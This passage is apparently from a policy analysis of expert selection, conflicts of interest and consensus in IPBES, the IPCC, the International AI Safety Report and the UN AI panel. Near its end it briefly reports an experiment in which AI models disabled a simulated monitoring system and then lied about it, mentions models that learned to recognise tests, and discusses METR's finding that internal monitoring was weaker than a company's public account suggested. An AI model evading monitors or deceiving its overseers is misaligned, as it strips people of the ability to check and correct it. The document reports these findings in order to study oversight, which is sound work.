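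| Lead author | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Writes sections of a chapter | About 5 months |
| Review editor | Multidisciplinary Expert Panel | Checks how authors handle comments | No set figure |
| Contributing author | The chapter's lead authors | Supplies a passage, graph or data | No set figure |
| Fellow | The assessment's management committee | Helps write a chapter, with a mentor | No set figure |
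| Expert reviewer | Nobody; reviewers register themselves | Comments on drafts | No set figure |

### Who got the places

IPBES chose more than 1,000 experts from more than 2,000 nominations for its first work programme. In *Engaging diverse experts in a global environmental assessment*, Timpte, Montana and colleagues (2018) checked how well the selections from the 2014 and 2015 calls met the criteria. For regions and nominators, they used the names IPBES had published by December 2015. For gender and discipline, they used an anonymised dataset that covered only the first two calls and listed a field of study for fewer than half the people in the first.

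Experts from the UN's Western European and Others group, which includes the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, held 34% of the places, compared with the 20% they would have had under an equal split between the five regions. Eastern Europe had the smallest share, at 10%, but it also has far fewer people than Africa or Asia, so an equal split is not obviously fair. The differences between countries were larger. Of the 91 governments whose nominees were selected, ten supplied 42% of the government-nominated experts. France had 46, while 22 countries had one each.

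Women made up 30% of the nominees in the first call and 32% of those selected. In the second call they made up 28% of the nominees but 39% of those selected, so a female nominee was roughly one and a half times as likely to be selected as a male nominee. The selectors could evidently correct the balance to some extent, but they could choose only from the people nominated, and only 22% of governments' nominees were women, according to the IPBES secretariat.

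The same was true of disciplines. In the second call, natural scientists were 84% of the nominees and 80% of those selected, while social scientists, excluding economists and lawyers, were 4% of both. These figures cover only the two groups that planned the regional assessments and the one on land degradation. In the less complete data from the first call, social scientists held 15% of the places. A degree is also a crude measure of expertise, since someone trained as a biologist may have spent twenty years working on land rights.

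The cap on stakeholders' nominees did not hold. By the published names, 147 organisations had put forward 260 of 1,021 experts, or about 25%.

Timpte and colleagues recommended six changes:

- advertise more widely, and explain to each discipline what it would gain from taking part
- reconsider the 20% cap
- set up regional partnerships in which countries coordinate their nominations
- raise more money for participation
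- support experts from outside the natural sciences, including in the leading roles
- widen the range of disciplines on the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel itself

Raising the cap is the most doubtful of these. It would give the selectors more people to choose from, and stakeholders nominated an especially large share of the task force on indigenous and local knowledge. But ten of the 14 organisations with the most nominees selected were headquartered in Western Europe. The group with the best regional balance, a task force on training and capacity, had only two stakeholder nominees among its 25 members. That is only one group, but a higher cap could well improve the mix of disciplines but worsen regional balance. Regional partnerships look more promising because they would change who gets nominated.

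### Taking part from a poorer country

The IPCC has been trying to include poorer countries for longer than IPBES has existed. Its first chair, Bert Bolin, warned that many developing countries did not trust assessments their own scientists had no part in. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. Hughes's *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel* sets out the IPCC's lessons for people designing a similar body on antimicrobial resistance (AMR).

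Problems start at the nomination stage. For the IPCC's fourth assessment, only about half of developing countries' focal points nominated anyone, compared with more than 90% in developed countries. Some scientists in poorer countries complained that their focal point did not know who the relevant experts were or chose people for political reasons. Others bypassed their government and were nominated by an international organisation or a rich country.

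The IPCC now requires at least one lead author from a developing country on each chapter, and normally has two or more. A trust fund pays for their travel but not their time, and it did not solve the problem of poor access to journals and reliable internet. When meetings went online during the pandemic, some authors lost all contact with their teams. Senior authors from rich countries often had a research assistant paid for by their government or university, while their counterparts from poorer countries usually had none. Some of those counterparts dropped out as the work piled up, but their names stayed on the chapters.

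An assessment's author list may not show who wrote it. Timpte and colleagues counted the people IPBES selected rather than those who did the writing, so their figures may make IPBES look better than it should. IPBES covers the costs of taking part for experts from developing countries, but five months of unpaid work is still a lot to ask of a lecturer with a full teaching load. Paying for an assistant might improve the text more than adding another author.

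### The writers of the International AI Safety Report

For the International AI Safety Report, the chair picks the writers. The procedures for the first report, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), gave the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on its scope, writing group and wording. He also appointed the senior advisers. The writers had to come from "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise", but the government set no quotas and asked no one else to nominate candidates.

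Mila's *Call for applications* shows what Bengio was looking for in early 2024. Applicants needed to be close to finishing a PhD, or to have equivalent experience. They needed significant expertise in misuse, systemic risks, testing frontier models, or risk management. They also had to belong to a leading academic programme or an AI civil society organisation, and could not work for a company. Mila encouraged people from countries with little voice in AI policy to apply. Those selected would be paid to draft one to ten pages in one or two weeks of full-time work.

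These terms are very different from those IPBES offers its lead authors. People who could never give up five months may be able to do two weeks of paid work, and the shorter period suits a subject that changes every few weeks. But the preference for "leading academic programs" works against applicants from poorer countries, even though Mila encouraged them to apply.

Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers for the 2026 edition. Eighteen gave a university or academic research institute as their affiliation, two were independent, and 13 worked elsewhere, several of them at organisations founded to work on the risks of advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. None gave an institution in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Affiliations show whose working conditions the writers know, though not where the writers grew up.

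The team did better at including a range of views. Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, are known for arguing that AI will spread slowly, much as earlier technologies did. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned for years that AI could escape human control, were also senior advisers, as were professors in Brazil, Chile and China.

Representation is mainly the job of the Expert Advisory Panel, which has little power. Under the procedures for the first report, the panel should meet at least twice. Its members do not choose the writers, and if they cannot agree on a point, the chair decides. Its membership started from the guest list of the Bletchley summit, so the only African countries it includes are Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

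Governments have also used their nominations in different ways. More than half of the people on the *International AI Safety Report* membership list of July 2025 were officials. Brazil, Chile, China and India sent professors, while Türkiye sent its industry ministry's director general for European Union and foreign relations, and the United States sent a lawyer from the Department of Commerce. Such officials can judge whether a chapter will make sense to a ministry, but few could be expected to spot a badly designed experiment. The 2026 edition names 29 nominating countries, and the United States is no longer one of them.

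Splitting the work this way solves the problem of the four-place chapter, because the writers can be specialists while other people represent their countries. However, a country without a writer can object to sentences but can't draft them. Bengio could partly address this, without giving up any authority, by asking each member of the Expert Advisory Panel to suggest two or three writers and choosing from those names as well.

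### From 2,600 candidates to 40

The UN chose its panel through an open competition. From 25 September to 31 October 2025, candidates could apply without a nominator by sending a form and a CV of up to three pages, both in English. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI, its applications, or related fields such as ethics, law and AI's effects on society and the economy. UN employees could not apply. Members are unpaid, and no more than two could share a nationality or an employer.

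The criteria were outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. The Secretary-General also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. Guterres reported in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications. About one applicant in 65 got a place. The UN did not explain in the call or its later FAQ how the reviewers weighed the criteria against one another. IPBES has to give its Plenary that kind of explanation, and the UN could do the same in 2029, when it replaces or reappoints the members.

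The General Assembly could only accept or reject the list as a whole. It accepted the list on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

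The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* shows that the objections differed in kind. The United States, which had asked for the vote, objected to the panel's existence. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" and told the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee because of links to a state-owned bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. Britain voted in favour but urged the panel's members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

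Choosing different members would not have satisfied the American objection. Two of the 40 members are American professors, so the panel has access to American expertise. But it lacks the support of the US government, which has the most direct authority over the leading AI companies. The US government has also dropped out of the Expert Advisory Panel, so neither AI assessment has its support.

The competition produced a panel closer to gender balance than IPBES. The UN Panel has 19 women and 21 men, whereas about a third of the IPBES experts were women. One likely reason is that the first IPBES call produced little more than three nominees for each place, so the selectors had much less room to correct an imbalance. The difference in regional balance is smaller. That comparison is rough because the UN figures below, taken from the UN's *Panel Members* page, are by nationality, while the IPBES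 figures mostly reflect who nominated the expert.

| UN regional group | IPBES experts, 2015 | UN Panel members, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Others | 34% | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Asia-Pacific | 21% | 10 (25%) |
| Africa | 17% | 8 (20%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 18% | 4 (10%) |
| Eastern Europe | 10% | 3 (7.5%) |

The panel is less widely spread by workplace than by nationality. More than half the members work in countries in the Western group. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt at ETH Zürich, Hoda Heidari of Iran at Carnegie Mellon and Rita Orji of Nigeria at Dalhousie University in Canada. Members who work abroad may still know their home countries very well. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But someone who does research in Ouagadougou or Kampala every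 day knows things about power cuts, prices and missing data that someone working abroad can easily forget.

The UN Panel's bigger weakness is its narrow range of disciplines. According to their short biographies, about 35 of the 40 members are scientists, engineers or physicians, and several of these work for technology companies. The others are a philosopher, a journalist, a former chief economist, a specialist in AI governance and a scholar of children's rights. Yet at least four of the panel's seven subject areas, including the economy and human rights, belong mainly to social science, law or the humanities. IPBES had the same problem and began to name the missing disciplines in its calls for nominations. The UN Panel cannot add members before 2029, but it can consult outside experts and should start with economists and lawyers.

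### One chair for two assessments

Several people have roles in both the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN Panel. The UN Panel also includes the two senior advisers, Ludermir and Schölkopf, and Balaraman Ravindran, whom India nominated to the Expert Advisory Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

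There is a good case for this continuity. The UN Panel's members had less than four months to produce a report on topics from farming to cyberattacks, so it helped to have a co-chair who had already published two editions and an interim version of a similar report. Few people have the confidence of both AI researchers and governments. The Panel's members also elected Bengio themselves, and they almost certainly knew about his other job.

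The case against is that Bengio has firm views about AI risk and states them publicly. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview for the launch of the 2026 edition, he said that some concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The evidence may well support both statements, but a minister who hears the same thing from two international bodies will probably count it as two independent opinions.

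Suppose each body gets one hard question in five wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same question one time in 25. If all their mistakes come from a shared outlook, both will be wrong one time in five, and the second report adds no protection against error. The real figure must lie in between, since most of the authors are different people.

Ideas may have passed from one body to the other. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma": governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The UN Panel's press release, as Xinhua reported it, described an "evidence challenge", in which the evidence may become clear too late to act on. This is much the same idea without the warning about acting too early. The similarity is weak evidence of Bengio's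 influence, because the problem is an old one in technology policy and any of the Panel's 40 members could have raised it.

Hughes found a clearer effect at the IPCC. Nearly all the support staff for a report used to work at the developed-country co-chair's institution, and that co-chair's ideas and research contacts came to dominate the text. The International AI Safety Report has a similar arrangement. Mila, Bengio's institute, shares the secretariat and recruited writers for the first report. At the UN Panel, by contrast, the UN supplies the staff, and Bengio is one of 40 people with a say over the text.

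Bengio also shares the UN post with Ressa, an arrangement that follows the IPCC's practice of pairing co-chairs from a richer and a poorer country. Ressa comes from a different profession and continent, but she warned in the same press release that the risks were too high and that humanity would miss AI's benefits if it continued on its current path. The pairing therefore broadens representation more than the range of views.

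The benefits of continuity probably outweighed the drawbacks in 2026, when the UN Panel was starting from nothing, but they will shrink each year as the other members gain experience. If one of the posts changes hands, it should be the chair of the International AI Safety Report, because that chair decides alone. When the first edition came out in January 2025, the British government announced that Bengio would stay on for that year, according to its page on the *International AI Safety Report*. The IPCC's member governments elect a chair and co-chairs for each round of reports. A fixed term would give the countries behind the Report a regular occasion to consider someone with a different outlook. Sceptical governments would find Bengio's conclusions much harder to dismiss if a chair who worried less about AI reached the same ones.

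## Conflicts of interest and capture

Yoshua Bengio's public statements about AI risk show that he holds a strong view, but not that he has a conflict of interest. IPBES treats bias and conflicts of interest as separate problems. In annex II of decision IPBES-3/3, which the Plenary adopted in January 2015, it defines a conflict of interest as a current interest that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage for any person or organisation. Bias is a strongly held point of view. Someone who believes a view is correct and does not stand to gain from it personally may be biased without having a conflict.

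Suppose an engineer and a professor are writing a chapter on how well companies monitor their AI agents. The engineer works for a company that sells agents and would lose customers if the chapter found the monitoring weak. The professor earns nothing from AI companies but has argued for years that people exaggerate the danger. The selectors can balance the professor with an author who thinks the opposite, but adding someone from a rival company would not balance the engineer, because both companies would benefit from a favorable finding. The engineer may be honest, but the IPBES policy is designed to avoid judging anyone's character or ability to set an interest aside.

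Capture is the systematic steering of an assessment towards the interests of a company, government, funder or school of thought. It affects the whole result, while a conflict of interest belongs to a person and may change nothing if that person is one author in a team of a hundred. A company could also capture an assessment whose authors have no conflicts, by deciding which data they see.

| Route | How someone could steer the assessment | What IPBES does about it |
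|---|---|---|
| Authors | An employee or grant-holder words a finding to suit whoever pays | Authors declare their interests to a committee |
| Reviewers | A company sends in hundreds of comments that all push the same way | Reviewers declare nothing, but IPBES posts their comments and the authors' replies |
| Funders | A donor pays only for the topics it wants covered | Authors declare who funds their research; the policy does not cover donations to IPBES itself |
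| Secretariat | Staff choose which papers and experts reach the authors | UN staff follow UN ethics rules, and other support staff declare their interests |
| Evidence | A company publishes flattering results and keeps back the rest | Reviewers can ask to see any unpublished source that the authors cite |

### The IPBES policy

IPBES requires conflict-of-interest declarations from the people who run it and from the co-chairs, coordinating lead authors, lead authors and review editors responsible for the text. They fill in a form before they are appointed and must report any later changes. The requirement does not cover contributing authors or expert reviewers.

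The form asks only for interests that are "significant and relevant". Financial interests can include jobs, consulting, investments, intellectual property and research funding, as well as the interests of a close relative or business partner. Other interests can include a seat on a company's advisory committee or an advocacy group's board, so environmental campaigners may have to declare interests just as company advisers do.

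A committee of nine reads the forms. Three members come from the Bureau, one comes from each of the five UN regions, and the ninth is a lawyer appointed by the organisation that hosts the secretariat. They look for *potential* conflicts, meaning circumstances that could lead "a reasonable person" to question someone's objectivity. If they think a conflict is real, they discuss it with the person and try to resolve it. An author might sell some shares, or stay out of the discussions and decisions that the interest affects. If nothing works, the author has to leave. The author can appeal to the Bureau, whose decision is final, but the committee's ruling stands in the meantime.

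This is a sensible procedure, mainly because someone other than the author makes the decision. Its biggest weakness is secrecy, since IPBES keeps the forms confidential and destroys them five years after the person's role ends. The committee reports on its activities before each Plenary session, but outsiders cannot check what a particular author declared or why the committee was satisfied.

The policy also covers only current interests. An author who left a company last month and kept no shares has nothing to declare, and apparently neither does one who hopes to join a company next year. This probably matters little for specialists in soil or wild bees, but it matters more in AI, where researchers often move between universities and companies that pay far better.

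### Pesticide makers and the pollinator assessment

IPBES selected the authors for its pollinator assessment, its first on a single theme, before the formal policy was in place. They included employees of agrochemical companies, and they had to judge, among other things, how far pesticides were harming bees. Governments, farmers and manufacturers were already arguing about neonicotinoids, a widely used group of insecticides. According to a case study that the co-chair's university submitted to the REF, Britain's research audit, the assessment involved 74 experts from universities and industry and a literature of more than 27,000 papers.

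*Publishing*, a December 2014 letter to *Nature* by Hochkirch, McGowan and Van Der Sluijs, called for rules on who may write biodiversity reports. It raised concerns about the chemical industry and conflicts of interest in the pollinator assessment. The letter came at an awkward time for IPBES, which *First thematic assessment on pollination* (Duperray, Hrabanski and Oubenal, 2017) describes as a young organisation seeking recognition and relying on procedures borrowed from the IPCC to make its assessments credible.

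Larigauderie (2015), the executive secretary of IPBES, replied in *Nature* with *Pollinator assessment* on 15 January 2015, the month the Plenary adopted the policy. The secretariat had already made its case in a note, which IISD (2014), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, summarised the day before the critics' letter appeared. In the note, the secretariat cited the rules on nomination, selection and outside review, and said that the Bureau had agreed on an interim conflict of interest policy and was already applying it to all experts.

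This is a fair answer to the charge that IPBES had no safeguards, but a weaker one to the charge that the safeguards let the wrong people in. If the Bureau did apply the interim policy to everyone, it must have reviewed the company employees and let them stay. That may have been reasonable, but outsiders could not tell because IPBES keeps such judgements confidential. Critics noticed the employees because it is easy to find out who someone works for. They would have had much more trouble spotting a professor with a grant from the same company.

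One of the critics, Jeroen van der Sluijs, had helped write a large review, published around the same time, which concluded that neonicotinoids were doing widespread ecological damage. In IPBES terms, this is at most a bias. It suggests that a panel without industry scientists would not automatically have been neutral on pesticides, though it does not weaken the argument about company employees.

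According to the German environment ministry, the BMU, the finished assessment reported preliminary evidence that pesticides such as neonicotinoids harm pollinators, but found the science too uncertain for a final verdict. It called for more field trials, especially on effects that weaken insects without killing them. It also found that most countries do not adequately consider harm to pollinators when they approve genetically modified crops. Agrochemical companies, which sell these crops as well as pesticides, are unlikely to have welcomed that finding.

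A pesticide maker would be fairly happy with "more research needed", but an honest author could also have written it, because a laboratory test on single bees does not show what happens to a colony in a real field. The European Union banned outdoor use of three neonicotinoids in 2018 after its food safety agency had reviewed further evidence, so the ban does not show that the IPBES assessment was wrong two years earlier. On balance the assessment does not look captured, though its wording on pesticides is cautious enough that a suspicious reader could still believe it was. The involvement of company employees reduced trust in IPBES somewhat, even if they never changed a sentence.

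### Company employees, donors and staff at the UN Panel

When governments negotiated the UN Panel, they disagreed about how close it should be to governments but widely agreed on protecting it from large technology companies. But four of its 40 members hold their main jobs at such companies in the United States, as Tony Oweke pointed out for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. Oweke also noted that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The count excludes members with links to companies elsewhere, such as the Russian member, whose links to a state-owned bank led Ukraine to object.

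Four people could have a lot of influence over a passage that five or six members draft, especially if they know the most about the subject, even though four cannot outvote 36. The selection rules do little to prevent this, since they allow two members from the same employer.

Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are "experts on mission", a UN legal status. The Panel says in its preliminary report that each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about their duties from any government or other source. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply. The promise would stop a company from telling an employee on the Panel what to write, but an employee whose pay depends partly on the company's share price would still know which findings would hurt that pay. The promise does not address such interests, which the IPBES form covers.

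The UN Panel's statement on its scientific independence mentions no published declarations of interests. Its preliminary report lists members by country, not employer, so readers must check the biographies on the UN's website to see which members work for companies. IPBES does not publish declarations either, but its Plenary at least adopted a policy that anyone can read. Oweke explains that governments left the UN Panel's rules of procedure undefined because they could not agree on detailed principles.

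The governments of Germany, Japan and Spain fund the panel, along with the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. No AI company is listed as a donor. The secretariat's acknowledgement says the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities" without these four donors, which shows how much it depends on them. The acknowledgement gives no amounts. Spain helped lead the negotiations that created the panel and presumably wants it to succeed, which is a fairly harmless interest. An offer from a donor to pay for a brief on one particular topic would be harder to accept. Publishing the amounts and any conditions attached to them would show whether a donor had funded a brief in this way.

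Staff can also have conflicts of interest, though these are less obvious. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and for a shrinking pool of donations, so governments wanted the UN to provide only administrative help. They also wanted that help to come from a working group of many agencies rather than from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, but that office coordinates the secretariat and handles fundraising and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including three from UNESCO and two from the International Telecommunication Union. Such agencies run AI training and policy programmes, and a finding that countries need more of these programmes would help the agencies raise money.

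The three people who helped the panel with drafting and editing work for United Nations University but answer to the panel on content, which is a good safeguard. The IPCC's experience with support staff from a co-chair's own institution suggests that this separation is worth keeping.

### The International AI Safety Report and its host

The International AI Safety Report is stricter about company employees. Mila's 2024 call for writers excluded them. AI companies took part in the 2026 edition only as reviewers, and the writers could reject their comments.

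This arrangement is better than the one IPBES used for pollinators because it draws on the companies' knowledge without making them authors. But company reviewers may have more influence than their role implies. If a developer writes that a passage misdescribes its model, a small team with a deadline will find it hard to argue, since the developer can check this and the team usually can't. If Bengio's team posted the companies' comments with its replies, as IPBES does, readers could see whether a correction had also made the finding milder.

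The British government's AI Security Institute, which shares the secretariat with Mila, also tests advanced models, so its experiments are part of the evidence that the writers have to judge. It also depends on the companies that develop these models for early access to them, and a chapter that embarrassed one of them could make that company less cooperative. There is no sign that this has changed the text, and the chair has the final say over it. Still, it would be safer if institute staff dealt with logistics and left company comments to Mila.

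Conflicts of interest can also bias an assessment towards alarm. Several writers work at organisations founded to reduce the risks of advanced AI, which may find it easier to raise money when people are worried. Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit he launched in 2025 to develop safer AI systems, and its case for funding is stronger if today's methods are inadequate. IPBES would ask about such a post but would not automatically treat it as a conflict. The printed affiliations show each writer's employer, but not their grants, shares or consulting work. A short public declaration from every writer would allow the same tests to be applied to those who worry about AI and those with a commercial interest in it.

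### When the company holds the evidence

Declarations of interest do not solve the problem of evidence that an assessment's authors never see. This problem is smaller in biodiversity, where ecologists who doubt a finding can usually collect their own field data. IPBES authors who want to cite an unpublished source must send a copy to the support unit and the secretariat, and reviewers can ask to read it. Authors may not cite a scientist's private communication at all.

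AI companies control much of the evidence on their own products. Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but only the developer has the training records, the internal monitoring logs and the models it has not released. The UN Panel, for example, cites Anthropic's own account of a spying campaign in which attackers used its AI, but had no practical way to inspect the logs behind that account. The panel's members acknowledge that the institutions needed for independent assessment of AI risk "remain embryonic".

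METR, a California non-profit that tests advanced models, has come closest to filling this gap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which act on goals their developers did not intend, was unlikely. One reason it gave was that safeguards, including monitoring AI use inside the company, would probably stop serious harm. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which contained material Anthropic had left out of the public one.

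In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples withheld from the public made them think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

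Someone who had read only the public report could therefore have correctly concluded that the risk was low, but for the wrong reason. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it may rise before the next annual assessment as the models improve. Governments will then have to rely more on the monitoring, which the public report made look better than it was.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or remove any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after its comments and kept all their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, because reviewers know about it while they write, and the public would probably never hear of a review that a company had stopped.

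METR negotiated better terms for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's employees had company equipment and desks. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, described their access as employee-level. They did about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and looked at internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Anthropic's AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

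Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could now disclose that information had been removed and whether any finding depended on it. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

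One difference between the public and private versions shows what an outside assessor could miss. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. An assessor who quoted the public sentence would have given governments a firmer answer than Anthropic's own staff had, although the sentence was not false. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it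 plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Secrecy does not always do this much damage. A year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators compared drafts with and without redactions and found the redactions justified on balance. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR stated there that no important evidence was missing except where noted. Outside readers can also lead a company to improve its reporting. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

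### Which remedies would work?

The simplest remedy is to exclude anyone with a company job. This would have spared IPBES the dispute over pollinators, and it is easy for the public to understand, but the assessment would lose what those people know. Pesticide makers run many of the trials that regulators require before approving a product, so their scientists know how those trials work and where they go wrong. Future Earth's *Bees in decline* praised IPBES for drawing on the knowledge of industries and farmers alongside science. An AI engineer may know things that may not appear in any paper, such as that a published safety figure covers only one product, or that colleagues abandoned a test because the models had learned to recognise it.

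Excluding company employees could also hurt regional balance, because in some poorer countries a foreign company's laboratory is one of the few places that pay for AI research. And it would not exclude professors whom companies fund. If the UN had also excluded everyone with an industry grant, it might have struggled to find enough technical experts for the 40 seats on its panel.

Disclosure takes little effort and should apply to everyone, including reviewers and people from campaigning organisations. A public line giving an author's employer, consulting clients and research funders would be enough for most readers. IPBES made its disclosure forms confidential to protect privacy, and a full list of someone's investments should stay private. Disclosure alone is a weak remedy, because a minister who learns that an author works for an AI company still has to guess how that affected the assessment.

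Recusal was more workable in principle for pesticides than it would be for AI. An employee of a pesticide maker could have stayed out of the pesticide passages and still helped with habitat loss, disease and climate, which also affect pollinators. The UN Panel covers jobs, schools, electricity, child safety, cyberattacks and regulation. A large AI company has a stake in all of them, so an employee who stayed out of every topic that affects the company could write little of the report.

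The better solution is to let company experts contribute without deciding the findings, as contributing authors at IPBES already do. Someone from an AI company could explain in writing how a monitoring system works, with their employer's name beside the text, but have no say in whether the system is judged adequate. IPBES does not require contributing authors to declare their interests, and it would need to change that before anyone copied this arrangement.

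The UN cannot easily exclude company employees from full membership of the panel before 2029, since the General Assembly has already appointed four. Until then, the panel could publish their interests beside their names and keep them from leading the drafting on their employers' products or on rules that would bind those employers. For the next term, the Secretary-General should not recommend anyone whose main employer builds the systems under assessment.

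That would still leave the evidence inside the companies. METR's work on one question at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. That is about six months of one person's time, more than IPBES expects from a lead author over three years. Forty unpaid experts cannot do such work for the whole industry, so the AI assessments will have to rely on specialist evaluators and judge how far to trust them.

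In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works on METR's investigations, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise a company could choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Even an unpaid evaluator has some reason to be lenient, because it needs the company to give it access again. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has said that access is worth less without expertise and tests that others can repeat (EconoTimes).

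The assessors should therefore ask about the terms of such a review before citing it. A company may reasonably remove a trade secret, but it should have no veto over the conclusions, and the evaluators should be free to state what it removed and whether a finding depends on it. METR's November terms come close to this. An assessor who cites the result should add, in the same sentence, that the public cannot see most of the evidence. IPBES reviewers would probably not accept a source on these terms, but for AI the alternative is often to cite the company's own public version, which is worse.

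Some of the UN Panel's members could also read confidential material on the few questions that matter most. Members who work for AI companies would then be a practical obstacle as well as a matter of trust. Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other developers, so it is unlikely to show that evidence to someone whose employer builds a competing model. The second half of IPBES's definition of a conflict of interest, on "unfair advantage", covers this case, although it seemed less important than objectivity in the assessment of bees.

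## Consensus, disagreement and dissent

Assessment authors would disagree about AI even if they had no financial interests and full access to company data. They can argue until one side concedes, publish both views, or use wording vague enough for everyone to accept. Vague wording is the easiest option and the hardest for readers to detect, partly because "the experts agree" can mean four different things.

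Consensus can mean agreement in the literature, where separate teams using different methods reach the same result. This kind of agreement can exist without a committee. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues give the example of genetically modified crops, where decades of work in toxicology, epidemiology and agricultural science converged on the finding that approved crops pose no greater health risk than conventional ones.

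Consensus can also mean agreement among authors, where each member of a writing team, asked in private, would call a given sentence true. A team can agree on something the literature leaves open, especially if the selectors chose people who think alike.

In a weaker sense, consensus means that nobody objected when the chair read out a sentence. Late in the evening, an author with doubts about a sentence outside their own subject may well let it pass. Finally, consensus can mean approval by governments, as when IPBES delegates agree on each line of a summary. This shows that governments can accept the sentence, though the scientists may have preferred a stronger one.

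Forty people can let a sentence pass without objection even though ten of them privately doubt it and the literature barely supports it.

### Facts, methods and values

Disagreements also differ in kind. For example, the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) describes an experiment in which researchers gave AI models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it.

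Two authors might disagree about whether the next generation of models could do this to a real monitoring system, which is a dispute about facts that better evidence could settle. They might instead disagree about whether an experiment with such an extreme instruction shows anything about ordinary use. This is a dispute about methods, and more experiments of the same type will not end it. Or they might agree that the chance of disaster is 1% but disagree about whether governments should spend heavily to reduce it. No experiment can settle that, because it depends on how much people care about a small chance of a very large harm.

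Authors should treat disagreements about facts, methods and values differently. They can say what evidence would resolve a factual dispute, and when they disagree about methods, they can report the results under each one. They have no special authority over values, so they should set out what follows from each position and leave the choice to the reader. According to Velasco and colleagues, for example, the debate over genetically modified crops now centres on ethics, economics and governance, so an assessor who reported only that "experts disagree about modified crops" would mislead people about their safety.

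### What IPBES asks of its authors

IPBES defines consensus loosely, stating in a footnote to its procedures that consensus "can incorporate a range of views based on the evidence". Lead authors must identify competing views with significant support, give the arguments for each, and discuss what minority opinions mean for decisions. They must also record any scientifically valid view that they cannot reconcile with the consensus. The procedures do not define "significant" or "valid", so lead authors have some freedom to decide which opposing views to include.

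Review editors limit that freedom. They may not edit text they wrote or reviewed, and they send the Multidisciplinary Expert Panel a written report on how the review went. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain, they must ensure that an annex describes them. However, IPBES tells them in its guide not to impose changes on the authors, so they can insist that the report describe a dispute but can't require changes to the finding that caused it.

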